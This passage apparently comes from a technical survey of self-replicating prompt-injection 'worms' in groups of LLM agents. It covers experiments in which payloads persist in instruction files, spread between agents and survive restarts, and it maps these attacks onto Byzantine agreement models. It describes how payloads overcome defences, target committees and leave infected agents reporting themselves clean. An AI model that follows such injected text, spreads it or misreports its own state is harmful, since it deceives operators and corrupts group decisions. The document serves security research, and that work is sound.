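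AgentWorm's payload also degraded when models had to write it out. Its authority weakened from one agent to the next, so that an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. Chains that began with direct messages averaged three hops out of a possible five. Chains that began with a web page or a skill package, where software copies the payload exactly, averaged 4.1 and 4.8 hops.

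Altered copies of the payload complicate cleaning, because searching every file for the attacker's original text will miss them. The alterations also mean that an infected agent is not necessarily Byzantine. A payload about approving a supplier's requests could reach all 31 agents but lose the part about the supplier as it was copied. The agents would then keep copying the harmless remainder and still vote correctly.

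### Models, tasks and warnings

Resistance varied widely between models in the chain experiment, and not simply with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first agent, whose SOUL.md the researchers had infected, deleted the payload and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when SOUL.md was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. The researchers had developed the payloads against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so other models might do worse against payloads designed for them. They also tried to develop payloads against Sonnet 4.6, including harmless ones, but failed.

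Agents with an empty SOUL.md were easier to infect, but a detailed personality gave little protection. One agent instructed to talk like a pirate installed the attacker's script and confirmed it in pirate slang. Agents with programming tasks spread the payload less, mainly because infected ones started working on leftover project files and didn't pass it on. The payload remains in the file when this happens and might take effect in a later session, but the experiment didn't measure that.

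The most effective protection was a short paragraph at the end of SOUL.md that warned the agent that other agents might carry ideas that try to spread themselves, and told it to refuse any request that included passing the request on. This stopped the action payloads completely. The researchers then spent 15 generations developing more than 150 payloads to overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first hop. Their explanation is that the payloads die out unless they include an explicit instruction to spread, which is what the warning describes.

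If that explanation is right, the warning might fail against messages like OpenAI's self-replicating email, in which a note asked the assistant to quote the message in its reply but did not ask it to make anyone else do anything.

Written rules worked much less well against AgentWorm than in the chain experiment. With no added rules, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials across four models. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. An explicit ban on changing workspace files at the request of messages, web pages or skills reduced it only to 37%. The two studies used different models, and none of Zhang's rules mentioned requests that spread themselves. AgentWorm's agents also kept arguing over several attempts and could use skill packages, which the rules did little to stop. The near-total protection in the chain experiment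 may not apply elsewhere.

In many of the meetings between an infected agent and a warned one, the warned agent persuaded the other to rewrite its SOUL.md. One cleaned file recorded which agent had caught the payload and advised more scepticism in future. This helps a group more than resistance alone, because it reduces the number of infected agents. But both the cure and the infection depend on an agent's willingness to rewrite its own instructions when another agent gives it a convincing reason, so an attacker could pose as the helper. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out that cleaning agents one at a time may not last, because those still infected can reinfect the others.

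### Moltbook and its local copy

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. Many of them run on OpenClaw, so it is an obvious place to look for such infections. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) covers 228,684 posts from the platform's first weeks. A language model classified 18.28% of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The malicious posts, 1.48% of all posts, included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run commands or install untrusted skills. Manipulation was the largest harmful category, though 10a Labs says its classifier may have overcounted it. Even so, agents that read Moltbook were regularly exposed to hostile instructions.

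There is little sign that the infections spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined about 700,000 posts made up to 18 March 2026, after removing one large spam campaign. They found about 2,000 posts, by some 400 accounts, that tried to spread something like a payload. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting at the same regular intervals wrote most of the posts. A few other agents followed the instructions and reposted, but they stopped when the seven did. The one partial exception was a mock religion for agents, whose installation command overwrote SOUL.md. Posts about it continued slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, though humans who had heard of it may have contributed. The search could find only public posts with fairly explicit wording, so it would have missed an agent that changed its files and never posted about it.

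The researchers also built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to develop payloads for it. A post could infect one agent, but no payload spread from that agent's posts to a second agent, even among agents with an empty SOUL.md and when the content was harmless. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages. Other posts also competed for their attention, and an infected agent's own post mixed the payload with other material it had read.

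A more successful version used an installation script to replace the agent's SOUL.md directly, so the model no longer had to copy the payload into the file. About 60% of attempts completed one hop with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, while the payload failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers didn't test longer chains. Once the script has run, the agent's judgement about what to write in its instruction file no longer matters, which is a reason to control such files with ordinary software.

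### Keeping the payload from coming back

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of control that OpenClaw operators can switch on. The first restricts which commands an agent may run. It blocked the attacker's task every time, but the payload still got into the instruction file in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the restriction, and was sent to other agents in 70%, compared with 76%. The restriction doesn't affect the separate tools the agent uses to edit its files and send messages, so an infected agent could still spread the payload while doing no visible harm itself.

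The second control, a sandbox, runs all the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards it when the session ends. The edit to AGENTS.md disappears with the container, which ends the persistent infection, and the attack's success rate fell to zero. However, the study checked for spreading only in a fresh conversation, so an agent might still forward the payload in the conversation where it first read it. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

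*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports a similar division in tests that removed agents' permissions. An agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but didn't spread the payload, while one that couldn't write files spread it but didn't stay infected. Removing both permissions stopped both the spread and the lasting infection, but the agent then couldn't do much work.

The paper therefore proposes to control the order of events instead. The dangerous sequence is that an agent writes text influenced by an attacker into a file, the software later loads the file into a model's context, and the model then takes a high-risk action, such as messaging another agent or changing a configuration file. The defence, called RTW-A, breaks the sequence in four ways:

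- The agent cannot edit its core instruction files while it runs. Only a signed update from an administrator can change them.
- The software labels files that contain outside text, or text written by a model that has read outside text. It won't load them into the context of an agent that can take high-risk actions.
- New memories go into a holding area. A program admits them to the memory that loads automatically only if they fit a fixed format that has no room for commands or rules.
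- Once a model has read outside content, the software blocks its high-risk actions or requires approval for them, until someone clears the context or an external check passes.

The paper proves that no payload can complete the sequence if the software intercepts every relevant read and action and the labels never get lost. The proof doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. RTW-A blocked all the paper's attacks in tests on one of the three agent programs, reportedly without disrupting normal work. However, the paper gives no figures for false alarms or delays.

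This restriction could seriously hamper a group, because in the paper, messages from other agents count as outside content and sending messages to them counts as a high-risk action. In the group of 31, every agent reads thirty messages in the first round, so in the second round none could send anything without approval. A simple program could give that approval if the messages were only votes, since "approve" and "refuse" leave no room for a payload. Agents that need to discuss a request in free text would be much harder to accommodate.

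### When an infected agent reports that it is clean

Suppose the operator has none of these controls and asks agent 7, after its restart, whether it is infected. The payload is in its instruction file, in the same plain text as the owner's rules, and nothing in the file shows who wrote which line. The model answers from a context that includes the payload as one of its instructions. It can truthfully report that it has followed its instructions and seen no attack, because the attack happened in a session it has no record of.

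One payload in the chain experiment included the explanation that the agent didn't remember writing the text because its context had been wiped. In a published transcript, a newly started agent read the payload in its SOUL.md and treated it as a project that it had chosen to continue in an earlier session. Written rules don't reliably stop an agent from following a payload either. When a protective rule and the payload were in the same file, AgentWorm's victims usually gave them equal weight and followed the payload, because it consisted of concrete numbered steps.

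A model can sometimes recognise the payload in its own instructions and delete it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Whether this happens depends on the model and on how much the text looks like an attack, so an operator can't treat a clean report as proof that the payload is gone. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* makes it a rule that only a check outside the model can clear the model's output.

An instruction file that should never change is easy to check. A program compares it with a copy the agent cannot edit, and any difference is an error. A memory file has no such correct version, because the agent is supposed to change it. Restoring a backup helps only if the backup predates the infection, and restoring it also deletes everything useful the agent has written since. A human reader may also miss a payload that has gradually changed to look like an innocent note.

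The classical theory of moving faults uses the term "cured node" for a member in a similar position, one that the intruder has left but whose stored state may still be wrong. An agent's stored state includes its instructions, so agent 7 may keep voting for the attacker without further contact. If the operator restarts eleven infected agents but leaves their instruction files unchanged, the group can begin its next session with more than ten faulty members and no attacker present.

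## Attackers who choose their targets in advance and attackers who choose as they go

The limit of ten faulty agents in a group of 31 restricts how many members an attacker controls, but not which ones or when the attacker picks them. Canetti, Feige and colleagues (1996) distinguish two kinds of attacker in *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation*. A non-adaptive attacker fixes the set of corrupted members before the computation starts. Later papers call this static corruption. An adaptive attacker picks members to corrupt during the run, based on what it has learned so far.

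Canetti and colleagues give the example of a dealer who stores a secret among the members of a group. The dealer picks a few members at random, splits the secret so that all the pieces are needed to recover it, and publicly announces who holds them. Suppose the group has 100 members and the attacker can corrupt 25. The dealer picks five holders, the square root of the number of possible victims, as in the original example. A static attacker, which chooses its 25 victims in advance, learns the secret only if they include all five holders, a chance of about 1 in 1,400. An adaptive attacker reads the announcement and corrupts the five holders, which is well within its limit of 25.

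### Four questions about an attacker

It is easy to use "adaptive" for any powerful attacker, but several different powers are involved. Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, lists them separately, and four of the distinctions matter here:

- When does the attacker choose its victims? It does so either before the run or during it.
- What can it see? With full information, it sees every message and the internal state of every member. With private channels, it sees inside only the members it has corrupted, though it also learns who writes to whom and how much.
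- How fast does it act, compared with a round of the protocol? It may need several rounds to take over a victim, or none.
- Can it release a victim? If not, everyone it ever corrupts counts towards f. If it can, f limits only the number of victims at any one time.

Adaptive attackers differ in how fast they can act. Abraham calls an attacker weakly adaptive if its victim finishes sending the current round's messages before the attacker takes control. An ordinary adaptive attacker takes control at once, but messages the victim has already sent still arrive. A strongly adaptive attacker can also delete those messages before anyone receives them.

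In *Formalizing Delayed Adaptive Corruptions and the Security of Flooding Networks*, Matt, Nielsen and Thomsen measure an attacker's speed by δ, the minimum time between targeting a member and controlling it. They apply this to networks where each member passes a message to a few random neighbours, who then pass it on. An attacker that could instantly corrupt all the sender's neighbours would stop the message. They prove that the message gets through if δ is at least the time it takes to reach a neighbour plus the time that neighbour needs to send it on.

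An attacker also gets much more from a member who has quietly kept old data than from one who erased it as instructed, as Canetti and colleagues point out. Agents are poor at this kind of erasure because their memory files and transcripts are designed to keep what they have read.

### When the choice of timing doesn't matter

If all 31 agents vote and an ordinary program runs a deterministic agreement protocol (one that makes no random choices), an adaptive attacker has no advantage over a static one. Suppose the adaptive attacker takes over agent 7 in round 3. A static attacker could have controlled agent 7 from the start and had it behave correctly for two rounds. The adaptive attacker would do better only if the first two rounds revealed something unpredictable, but Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025) note in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* that everything in a deterministic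 run is predictable. The protocol can therefore tolerate up to ten compromised agents in both cases.

Randomised protocols can also tolerate just under a third of their members being faulty, but an adaptive attacker can slow them down. Many use a shared coin flip to break deadlocks. In a simple version, each member announces +1 or −1 at random, and the sign of the total decides the flip. With 100 honest members, the total is typically about ten away from zero, so a few faulty members usually can't change its sign.

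Dufoulon and Pandurangan prove that this coin works with up to √n/2 faulty members, or five in a group of 100, even if the attacker picks them after seeing the flips. An attacker with 25 victims in that group could usually reverse the sign. Their protocol therefore has smaller committees produce the coin. Spoiling a committee's coin uses up some of the attacker's corruptions, so the protocol needs more rounds when the attacker can corrupt more members. Against a static attacker, other protocols finish in a number of rounds proportional to log n.

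### A committee of seven

If each of 100 agents sends a message to every other agent, one round takes 9,900 messages, and language models have to read them all. The group would need far fewer messages if a program drew seven agents at random and the other 93 accepted the majority vote of those seven. An attacker who can corrupt 25 of the 100 agents would then need four of the seven to control the vote.

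A static attacker has to pick its 25 before the draw. The chance that at least four of them end up on the committee is

P = Σ C(25, k) × C(75, 7 − k) / C(100, 7), summed over k = 4 to 7,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This comes to 6.3%. A committee of 21 would reduce it to about 0.2%. Abraham, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited*, note that the error falls exponentially as the committee grows, as long as the corrupted members are in the minority overall and the attacker picks them independently of the draw.

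These figures assume that a trusted program counts the votes. If the seven members instead have to reach agreement among themselves without signatures, they can tolerate only two faulty members, and the chance of drawing three or more is 24%.

An adaptive attacker that learns who is on the seven-member committee before they vote corrupts four of them and wins every time. Enlarging the committee to 21 doesn't help, because the attacker can corrupt up to 25 agents and needs only eleven. The committee would need about 50 members before a majority was more than the attacker could corrupt.

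Adaptivity helps the attacker this much only if it can see the list of members and corrupt them before they finish voting. Otherwise its chance goes back to 6.3%.

### Drawing members secretly and briefly

Algorand, a cryptocurrency whose users must agree on a shared ledger, exploits both of these limits (Chen and Micali, 2016). Each user runs a private lottery on their own computer, with the result determined by their secret key and some public data. Winners join a committee and get a proof that anyone can check. Nobody else knows that a user is on the committee until that user sends a message with the proof attached. The attacker can then corrupt the user instantly, but can't "call back" the message.

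The protocol has several steps, so a member who had to speak again would be a target. A second paper with the same main title, *Algorand*, by Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, explains that each member speaks only once and a new committee handles the next step. Any user can replace a member because members keep no private state except their keys. The paper also describes an earlier design in which a committee serves for about a day, which is safe only against an attacker who needs longer than that to compromise its members.

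If committee members are chosen secretly and serve briefly, a fast adaptive attacker has no better odds than a static one. But brief service also requires drawing more committees, and each draw gives the attacker another chance at a majority. If the attacker has 25 of the 100 agents and a program draws ten committees of seven, the chance that at least one has a corrupted majority is 48%. With committees of 21, it is about 2%. Small groups of agents would therefore save less by using committees than Algorand does, because a safe committee is a larger share of a small group. Algorand can draw from millions of users, and Chen and Micali have about 1,500 of them do the computation.

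The method also depends on assumptions about the attacker and the members. Abraham and colleagues prove that if an attacker can delete messages after members have sent them, any agreement protocol needs a number of messages that grows with the square of f, so small committees can't be enough. The protocol in *Not a COINcidence* (2020), in which each committee sends exactly one message over a network with unpredictable delays, also assumes that attackers can't delete sent messages. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) objects that an attacker could pay members to reveal their role early, or to sell keys they should have destroyed.

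Agents could violate both assumptions without being paid. If they exchange messages through files in a shared folder, an infected agent with permission to edit the folder can delete another agent's vote before anyone reads it. An agent told that it is on a secret committee may mention this in a shared channel if someone gives it a plausible reason. A designer can prevent the deletion with a log that agents can only add to. The disclosure is harder to prevent in software unless committee members can write nothing except their vote.

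An even bigger difference is that reading a message in Algorand doesn't corrupt the reader. If a member of an agent committee sends all 100 agents a message containing a payload, it exposes the members of every later committee, although nobody knows yet who they will be. Keeping the draw secret doesn't prevent this, because an attacker whose payload works on any reader doesn't need to know who the members are.

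### The author of a planted document

The supplier in the running example doesn't know which agent will open the poisoned PDF, and may never learn more than whether the group approved the request. If the payload spreads, however, its copies can react to things the supplier never sees. The answers to the four questions differ accordingly:

| Question | The supplier | The payload, once it spreads |
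| --- | --- | --- |
| When are the victims chosen? | Before the run, if the supplier aims at anyone in particular | During the run, as infected agents write to others |
| What is visible? | Perhaps only the final decision | Whatever the infected agents can read |
| How fast does the attack act? | Once, whenever an agent opens the file | Usually one round per hop, or longer through stored files |
| Can it release a victim? | No | Not deliberately, though a restart may clean an agent |

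The supplier's column looks static because the text doesn't change after the supplier sends it, and nothing that happens in the group affects what the supplier does. Some experiments assume this. For example, *TAMAS* (2025), a set of tests for attacks on groups of agents, models a compromised agent by changing only that agent's system prompt. This suits a payload that makes an agent misbehave without passing anything on.

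Even then, the 6.3% from the committee example may not apply. That figure assumes that the draw is independent of which agents the attacker corrupts. If the committee's job is to review the supplier's documents, its seven members are the agents that open the PDF. If they all run the same model and the payload works on it, the supplier gets all seven votes without knowing who is on the committee. A blind attacker then does as well as an adaptive one, because the group's own procedure delivers the payload to the committee. One remedy is to have other agents read the documents and give the committee only data in a fixed format.

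The case for calling the attacker adaptive rests on the payload. The data theft attack in *Prompt Infection* showed that one text can contain different orders for agents with different roles. It could, for instance, tell ordinary agents to pass the text on and committee members to change their vote. In the cryptographic definitions, the attacker is an algorithm, and it counts as adaptive if its choice of victims depends on what happens during the run, even if the person who wrote it is no longer watching. A payload that tells an infected agent to find out who approves payments and write to that agent is an adaptive strategy in this sense, carried out by the infected agent's own model.

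Such a payload is still much weaker than the attacker in the theorems, which combines all its victims' information, coordinates them perfectly and never fails to corrupt a chosen victim. Two infected agents share information only if one writes to the other, and a model may ignore the payload or garble it. The payload's speed matches Abraham's weakly adaptive grade quite closely, because an agent becomes infected by reading its incoming messages, after it has sent its own for that round. If seven committee members each vote once, at the same time and without reading each other's messages, they can't infect one another before the vote. If they write in turn into a shared chat, an early member can infect all those who write later. The last member to write also sees all the other votes before voting, so if it is corrupted, it is what the theory calls a "rushing" attacker.

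The static model is reasonable when agents can't pass on instructions, provided that the designer checks which agents read outside documents. When agents can pass on instructions, it is safer to assume an adaptive attacker with a delay of one round. Matt and colleagues prove that a protocol secure against a fast attacker is also secure against a slower one, so overestimating the attacker's speed reduces efficiency but not security.

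### Attackers who revise the text

Researchers who test defences against prompt injection also use the words "static" and "adaptive", but to describe the attack text rather than the choice of victims. *RAISED* (2026) calls an injection static if the attacker chose it independently of the model under attack, and adaptive if the attacker repeatedly queries that model and improves the text based on its responses. A supplier who sends one PDF is static in this sense, even if the payload then spreads adaptively through the group. If the supplier gets a refusal and sends a reworded PDF the next day, they are starting to adapt, but with very little feedback.

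Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules) and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that a more capable automated attacker could still reliably make models follow instructions in tool output, including models that had seemed robust in public tests. The instructions were random harmless actions, so a model couldn't pass by recognising the action as dangerous. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fixed tests often greatly overestimate how well defences work.

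These results concern attackers who can test a defence many times, which the supplier with one PDF can't do. But if the group uses a public model and a widely available agent program, an attacker may be able to practise on a copy. Low success rates measured with fixed attack text are therefore weak evidence that few agents will become infected. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that controls outside the model, such as programs that restrict what an agent may do, have not yet been tested as systematically against adaptive attackers.

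Software can also adapt its attack to each victim without a human operator, as the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* did on an isolated test network. The worm used weaknesses in the machines' software rather than prompt injection, so the result doesn't show that an injected prompt could adapt to each agent in a group.

### What adaptive corruption still assumes

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical guarantees don't apply to networks of agents, partly because the standard model assumes a fixed, known number of Byzantine members and infection changes that number during the run. This claim is too strong, because the model fixes only the maximum, f, and adaptive corruption allows the number to grow up to that limit. In the group of 31, the number of infected agents could grow from one to four and then nine,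 and the agreement protocol would still work.

The guarantee fails if an eleventh agent is corrupted. The theory limits an adaptive attacker to ten corruptions by definition, but a payload has no such limit, and each agent it infects can send it to others.

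## Faults that move: the mobile Byzantine models

A limit on the total number of victims suits a group that nobody repairs during the run. If an operator cleans agents while the attacker keeps infecting new ones, the total can pass ten even though no more than ten agents are ever faulty at once. In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) therefore limited the number of members faulty at any one time and let the attacker reach every member eventually.

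### Ostrovsky and Yung's attacker

The attacker has t pebbles, which it places on any t of the n machines at the start of each round. A pebble gives the attacker complete control of a machine, so it can read and rewrite the machine's memory and send any messages from it. When the attacker removes a pebble, the machine reboots in the next round. The reboot erases the working memory, loads a fresh copy of the software from read-only storage and supplies new random numbers, since the attacker may have read the old ones.

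Lifting a pebble stands for an operator detecting the virus and cleaning the machine. The attacker chooses which machines are cleaned, so it can keep a machine infected indefinitely.

Ostrovsky and Yung prove that a group can keep a secret and compute correctly over a long run if the attacker controls at most a certain constant fraction of the machines in each round. This holds even if every machine is compromised at one time or another. Their method includes splitting stored data among the machines and repeatedly replacing the pieces.

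Their proof assumes that infection spreads no faster than recovery. Otherwise the virus eventually takes over the whole system, which they call "a hopeless case". To support this assumption, they cite a study of computer viruses in which infections grew exponentially at first and then levelled off at some fraction of the machines.

The defence also requires the machines to exchange messages constantly. Ostrovsky and Yung say these messages don't spread the virus because their special form guarantees they are virus-free. Among AI agents, bare votes would meet this condition, but free-text discussion would not.

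### Rounds, intruders and cured nodes

Juan Garay applied the idea of moving faults to Byzantine agreement in 1994, and later papers changed the details of his model. *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement* (Bonnet, Defago and colleagues, 2014) compares several versions. Time runs in rounds, and in each round every member sends messages, receives messages, and computes its new state.

An intruder is a fault that occupies one member at a time and can move to another. There are at most f intruders. The papers call an intruder a malicious agent, a term unrelated to AI agents. A member is faulty while an intruder occupies it and cured in the round after the intruder leaves. Otherwise it is correct.

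The intruder can rewrite its host's stored data and make the host send different messages to different members. It cannot forge another member's identity or change the program, because each member's identity and program are in tamper-proof memory. A cured member therefore runs the right program on data that may be wrong.

Members cannot agree once and stop, because an intruder can overwrite a decision. In Bonnet's protocol, the members keep sending each other their decisions forever, and each adopts any value it receives from at least n − 2f members. With 31 members and six intruders, each round has up to six faulty members and six cured ones, leaving at least 19 correct. The other twelve are too few to send 19 matching messages, so a cured member recovers the true decision within one round.

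### The four models

The four standard models differ mainly in what happens to a cured node. They come from Garay (1994), Buhrman, Garay and Hoepman (1995), Sasaki and colleagues (2013), and Bonnet and colleagues (2014). The last column gives the largest f for 31 members.

| Model | When intruders move | Does a cured node know it was cured? | What a cured node may send | Members needed | f for 31 |
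| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buhrman, Garay and Hoepman | With the messages, between sending and receiving | Yes | Correct messages, because it repairs its state before it next sends | n > 3f | 10 |
| Garay | Between rounds | Yes | Nothing for one round | n > 4f | 7 |
| Bonnet and colleagues | Between rounds | No | A message that may be wrong, but is the same for everyone | n > 5f | 6 |
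| Sasaki and colleagues | Between rounds | No | Whatever the intruder left in its outgoing queue, possibly different for each recipient | n > 6f | 5 |

Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, explain the pattern with an older formula for groups with several kinds of fault. Let a be the number of members that may send different messages to different recipients, s the number that send the same wrong message to everyone, and b the number whose fault is obvious to all, such as silence. Then the group needs

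n > 3a + 2s + b.

In every model, the f occupied members add 3f to the bound on group size. In Garay's model, the f cured members are silent, which adds f. In Bonnet's, they send the same wrong message to everyone, which adds 2f. In Sasaki's, they can send different wrong messages to different members, as occupied members can, which adds another 3f. In Buhrman's, no member is in the cured state when messages are sent, so nothing is added.

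### Exact and approximate agreement

The formula comes from work on approximate agreement, where each member starts with a number and the final numbers only have to be close together. For example, if 31 agents each estimate a fair price for an order, their final estimates must lie within a small margin of each other and within the range of the honest members' starting estimates. In the algorithms that Bonomi and colleagues study, each member repeatedly collects everyone's number, discards the extremes and averages some of the rest.

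Exact agreement, as in a vote to approve or refuse, is a different problem from approximate agreement, so its bounds need separate proofs. Researchers have proved that, for exact agreement in Buhrman's, Bonnet's and Sasaki's models, the number of members given in the table is both necessary and sufficient. Bonomi and colleagues obtain the same three bounds for approximate agreement.

The minimum number of members is less settled in Garay's model. Garay's protocol for exact agreement needed n > 6f, and Banu and colleagues reduced this to n > 4f in 2012. Bonnet and colleagues listed as an open question whether fewer members could be enough. Pan and Potop-Butucaru write in the abstract of *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World* that agreement requires at least 4f + 1 members, but in their conclusion they call this only the best known bound. A known protocol can therefore handle seven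 intruders with 31 members, but it is unclear whether any protocol could handle more.

Bonomi and colleagues give a proof that approximate agreement is impossible in Garay's model when n ≤ 4f. But the proof compares only what members receive in a single round, so it doesn't cover algorithms that also use what they received earlier. Such algorithms can work with 7f/2 + 1 members, rounded up, so a group of 31 can tolerate eight intruders.

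The bound also changes with the task. *Tight Mobile Byzantine Tolerant Atomic Storage* (2015) covers servers that hold a shared value for others to read and write. No algorithm can provide this storage with n ≤ 3f in Garay's model or n ≤ 4f in Bonnet's and Sasaki's. With exactly 3f servers in Garay's model, a reader could get f true answers, f false ones and silence from the rest, and could not tell which answers were true.

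### Why five members cannot tolerate one intruder

Bonnet and colleagues prove their bound with a group of five members, A to E, and one intruder. They assume that some deterministic protocol always reaches agreement in this group, and consider three runs of it.

| Run | Where the intruder is | Starting values of the honest members | What they must decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alternates between A and B | C, D and E start with 0 | 0 |
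| 2 | Alternates between C and D | A, B and E start with 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Always on E | A and B start with 1, C and D with 0 | All the same value |

In run 1, the intruder starts on A. B starts with corrupted data, since the model lets one other member begin as if an intruder had just left it. The intruder makes A send everyone exactly what A sends in run 2, where A is honest. Before leaving, it writes into A's memory the data A would have at that point in run 2.

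In the next round, the intruder is on B and A is cured. A runs the correct program on the planted data, so it again sends what it sends in run 2. A may then use the messages it receives to correct its memory, but the intruder returns before A can send anything based on the corrected data. The intruder does the same to B in the alternate rounds. A and B therefore always look to C, D and E like honest members that started with 1.

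Run 2 mirrors run 1. C and D always send the same messages as in run 1, so they look like honest members that started with 0.

In run 3, A, B, C and D are honest. The intruder on E sends A and B the messages E sends in run 2, and C and D the messages E sends in run 1.

C starts with 0 in both run 1 and run 3. It receives the same messages in the first round of both, so it computes the same new state, and the same holds in every later round. C decides 0 in run 1, so it must also decide 0 in run 3, and so must D. By the same reasoning, A and B cannot distinguish run 3 from run 2, so they decide 1 in run 3. The honest members of run 3 disagree, so no such protocol exists.

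The result extends to larger groups in the same way as the result for three members and one traitor. Thirty members can't tolerate six intruders, because they can be split into five groups of six, but 31 members can. The proof also works for approximate agreement, since C must still end at 0 and A at 1.

The argument depends on A not knowing that it is cured. In Garay's model, A would know, and would stay silent in every second round of run 1. In run 3 A is honest and always sends, so C could tell the two runs apart.

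### A member that no intruder visits

*Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network in the Presence of a Mobile Adversary* (Dowden, 2017) restates a result from Garay's paper for a stricter requirement, that every member not faulty in the final round must agree. No protocol can guarantee this if a single intruder is free to visit every member, even in a very large group.

The protocols therefore assume that some member stays clean for a long time. In Bonnet's protocol, each of the n members takes a three-round turn as coordinator, and the group settles on one value during the turn of a coordinator that stays clean. This requires one member to stay clean for all 3n rounds, or 93 rounds in the group of 31. If every agent writes to every other in each round, the group sends 86,490 messages in that time.

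At least one member must stay clean, though nobody has to know which one. In a group of agents that all run the same model and read each other's text, it isn't obvious that any would. A designer could include an ordinary program without a language model as a member, since it can't follow injected text. But a designer who trusts that program could have it count the votes directly and avoid most of the protocol.

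### Which model resembles a group of agents

Suppose agent 7 followed a payload. The operator has since removed the payload but missed a false note in the agent's memory file saying that the supplier passed an audit. Agent 7 now runs correctly, but it relies on the note and gives everyone the same false claim. This is very close to the cured node in Bonnet's model. The 31 agents could then tolerate six intruders instead of ten, provided that agent 7 recovers as fast as the model assumes.

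Garay's model fits if ordinary software detects the change to agent 7's files, cleans them and keeps the agent silent for a round. The agent's report that it is clean isn't enough, since a planted instruction can influence that report. *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2023) uses an oracle, a service outside the protocol that notifies a member when an intruder has left it. A stronger oracle also reports when the intruder arrived. With an agent's arrival report, the operator could work out which backup of its memory file is old enough to be safe.

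Sasaki's model fits the case where an infected agent schedules messages before the operator cleans it. Those messages go out in the next round and can differ from one recipient to another.

Intruders in Buhrman's model travel only with messages, as a payload does, but this resemblance doesn't justify allowing ten intruders. The model's bound of 3f is lenient because a member knows when an intruder has left it and can repair itself from the others' messages before it sends again. An agent that has just passed on a payload usually still carries it.

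None of the four models covers a payload in agent 7's instruction file. In the classical models, each node's program is in tamper-proof memory, so a cured node always follows the correct protocol. An agent's model weights may be equally safe, but much of its behavior depends on instruction files that it can often edit. An agent with a planted instruction therefore remains fully Byzantine, rather than cured, after the attacker leaves.

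The timing may not match either, because agents work at different speeds and a payload can wait in a file for days. *Optimal Storage under Unsynchrononized Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2017) does not tie movement to rounds. Each intruder has its own minimum stay and can move at any time after that. The paper notes that properties proved for intruders that all move together don't carry over.

Some moving faults do harm without making any member send false messages. Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderless*, consider an attacker that moves between members, crashing one at a time. Many agreement protocols rely on a leader in each stage and never finish if the attacker crashes every leader in turn. Their protocol lets several leaders make proposals. After members vote on the proposals they have seen, a hidden random value determines which leader has priority, so the attacker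 doesn't know in time which leader to crash. A payload that tells an agent to stop answering would be a fault of this kind if it moved to each new coordinator.

### Stopping members from telling different stories

Designers can reduce the number of members needed by preventing faulty ones from sending conflicting messages. Pan and Potop-Butucaru give each member a trusted counter, a small tamper-proof component that attaches a number and a certificate to every message. The counter never gives two messages the same number, so a faulty member can't pass off two different versions as the same message.

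With this component, a protocol needs 3f + 1 members in Garay's model and 2f + 1 in Buhrman's. For a group of 31, the largest f it can tolerate rises from 7 to 10 in Garay's model and from 10 to 15 in Buhrman's. Pan and Potop-Butucaru prove that no deterministic protocol can work with fewer members.

Agents get much the same benefit by writing all their messages to a shared log that nobody can edit, but like any shared history, the log exposes all of them to a payload at once. The counter certifies that a message has only one version, but it doesn't check what the message contains.

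### When corruption outlasts the intruder

All four models assume that cured nodes recover quickly, which Bonomi and colleagues prove for approximate agreement. A cured node collects the other nodes' numbers, discards the extremes and computes a correct value by the end of the round, so there are never more than f cured nodes at a time.

An agent with a planted note may not recover in one round. Suppose corruption lasts for d further rounds after an intruder leaves, and each intruder moves to a new member every round. In any given round, f members are occupied, f were left one round ago, f were left two rounds ago, and so on back to d rounds ago. The number of members that are wrong at once can then reach

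f(1 + d).

With 31 members and two intruders, d = 4 gives ten wrong members, which equals the static limit, and d = 5 gives twelve, which exceeds it. A single intruder reaches the limit at d = 9. If the corruption never fades, that intruder corrupts eleven members by round 11 and all 31 by round 31, while occupying only one at a time.

This is an illustration, not a theorem, and the true limit could be higher or lower. Counting every leftover error as a full Byzantine fault can be too pessimistic. Bonnet's protocol tolerates six occupied members and six cured ones because the cured ones send everyone the same message. The static limit can also be too generous, because it applies to a fixed set of faulty members and here the set changes.

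As Dowden describes it, Reischuk's 1985 protocol works if fewer than a sixth of the members are faulty at some point during any interval of three rounds. In that time, f intruders that move every round can visit 3f different members, so a group of n members needs n > 18f. A group of 31 could then tolerate one intruder. Dowden's improved version needs only n > 6f, so much of the original requirement came from the protocol and not from the movement of the intruders.

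The value of d for real agents depends on how long a round is. In every trial, Zhang and colleagues found the payload still in the agent's instruction file after five restarts. If each session counts as one round, d is at least 5 for that attack. If a session contains many rounds of messages, d is far larger.

### Moving and multiplying

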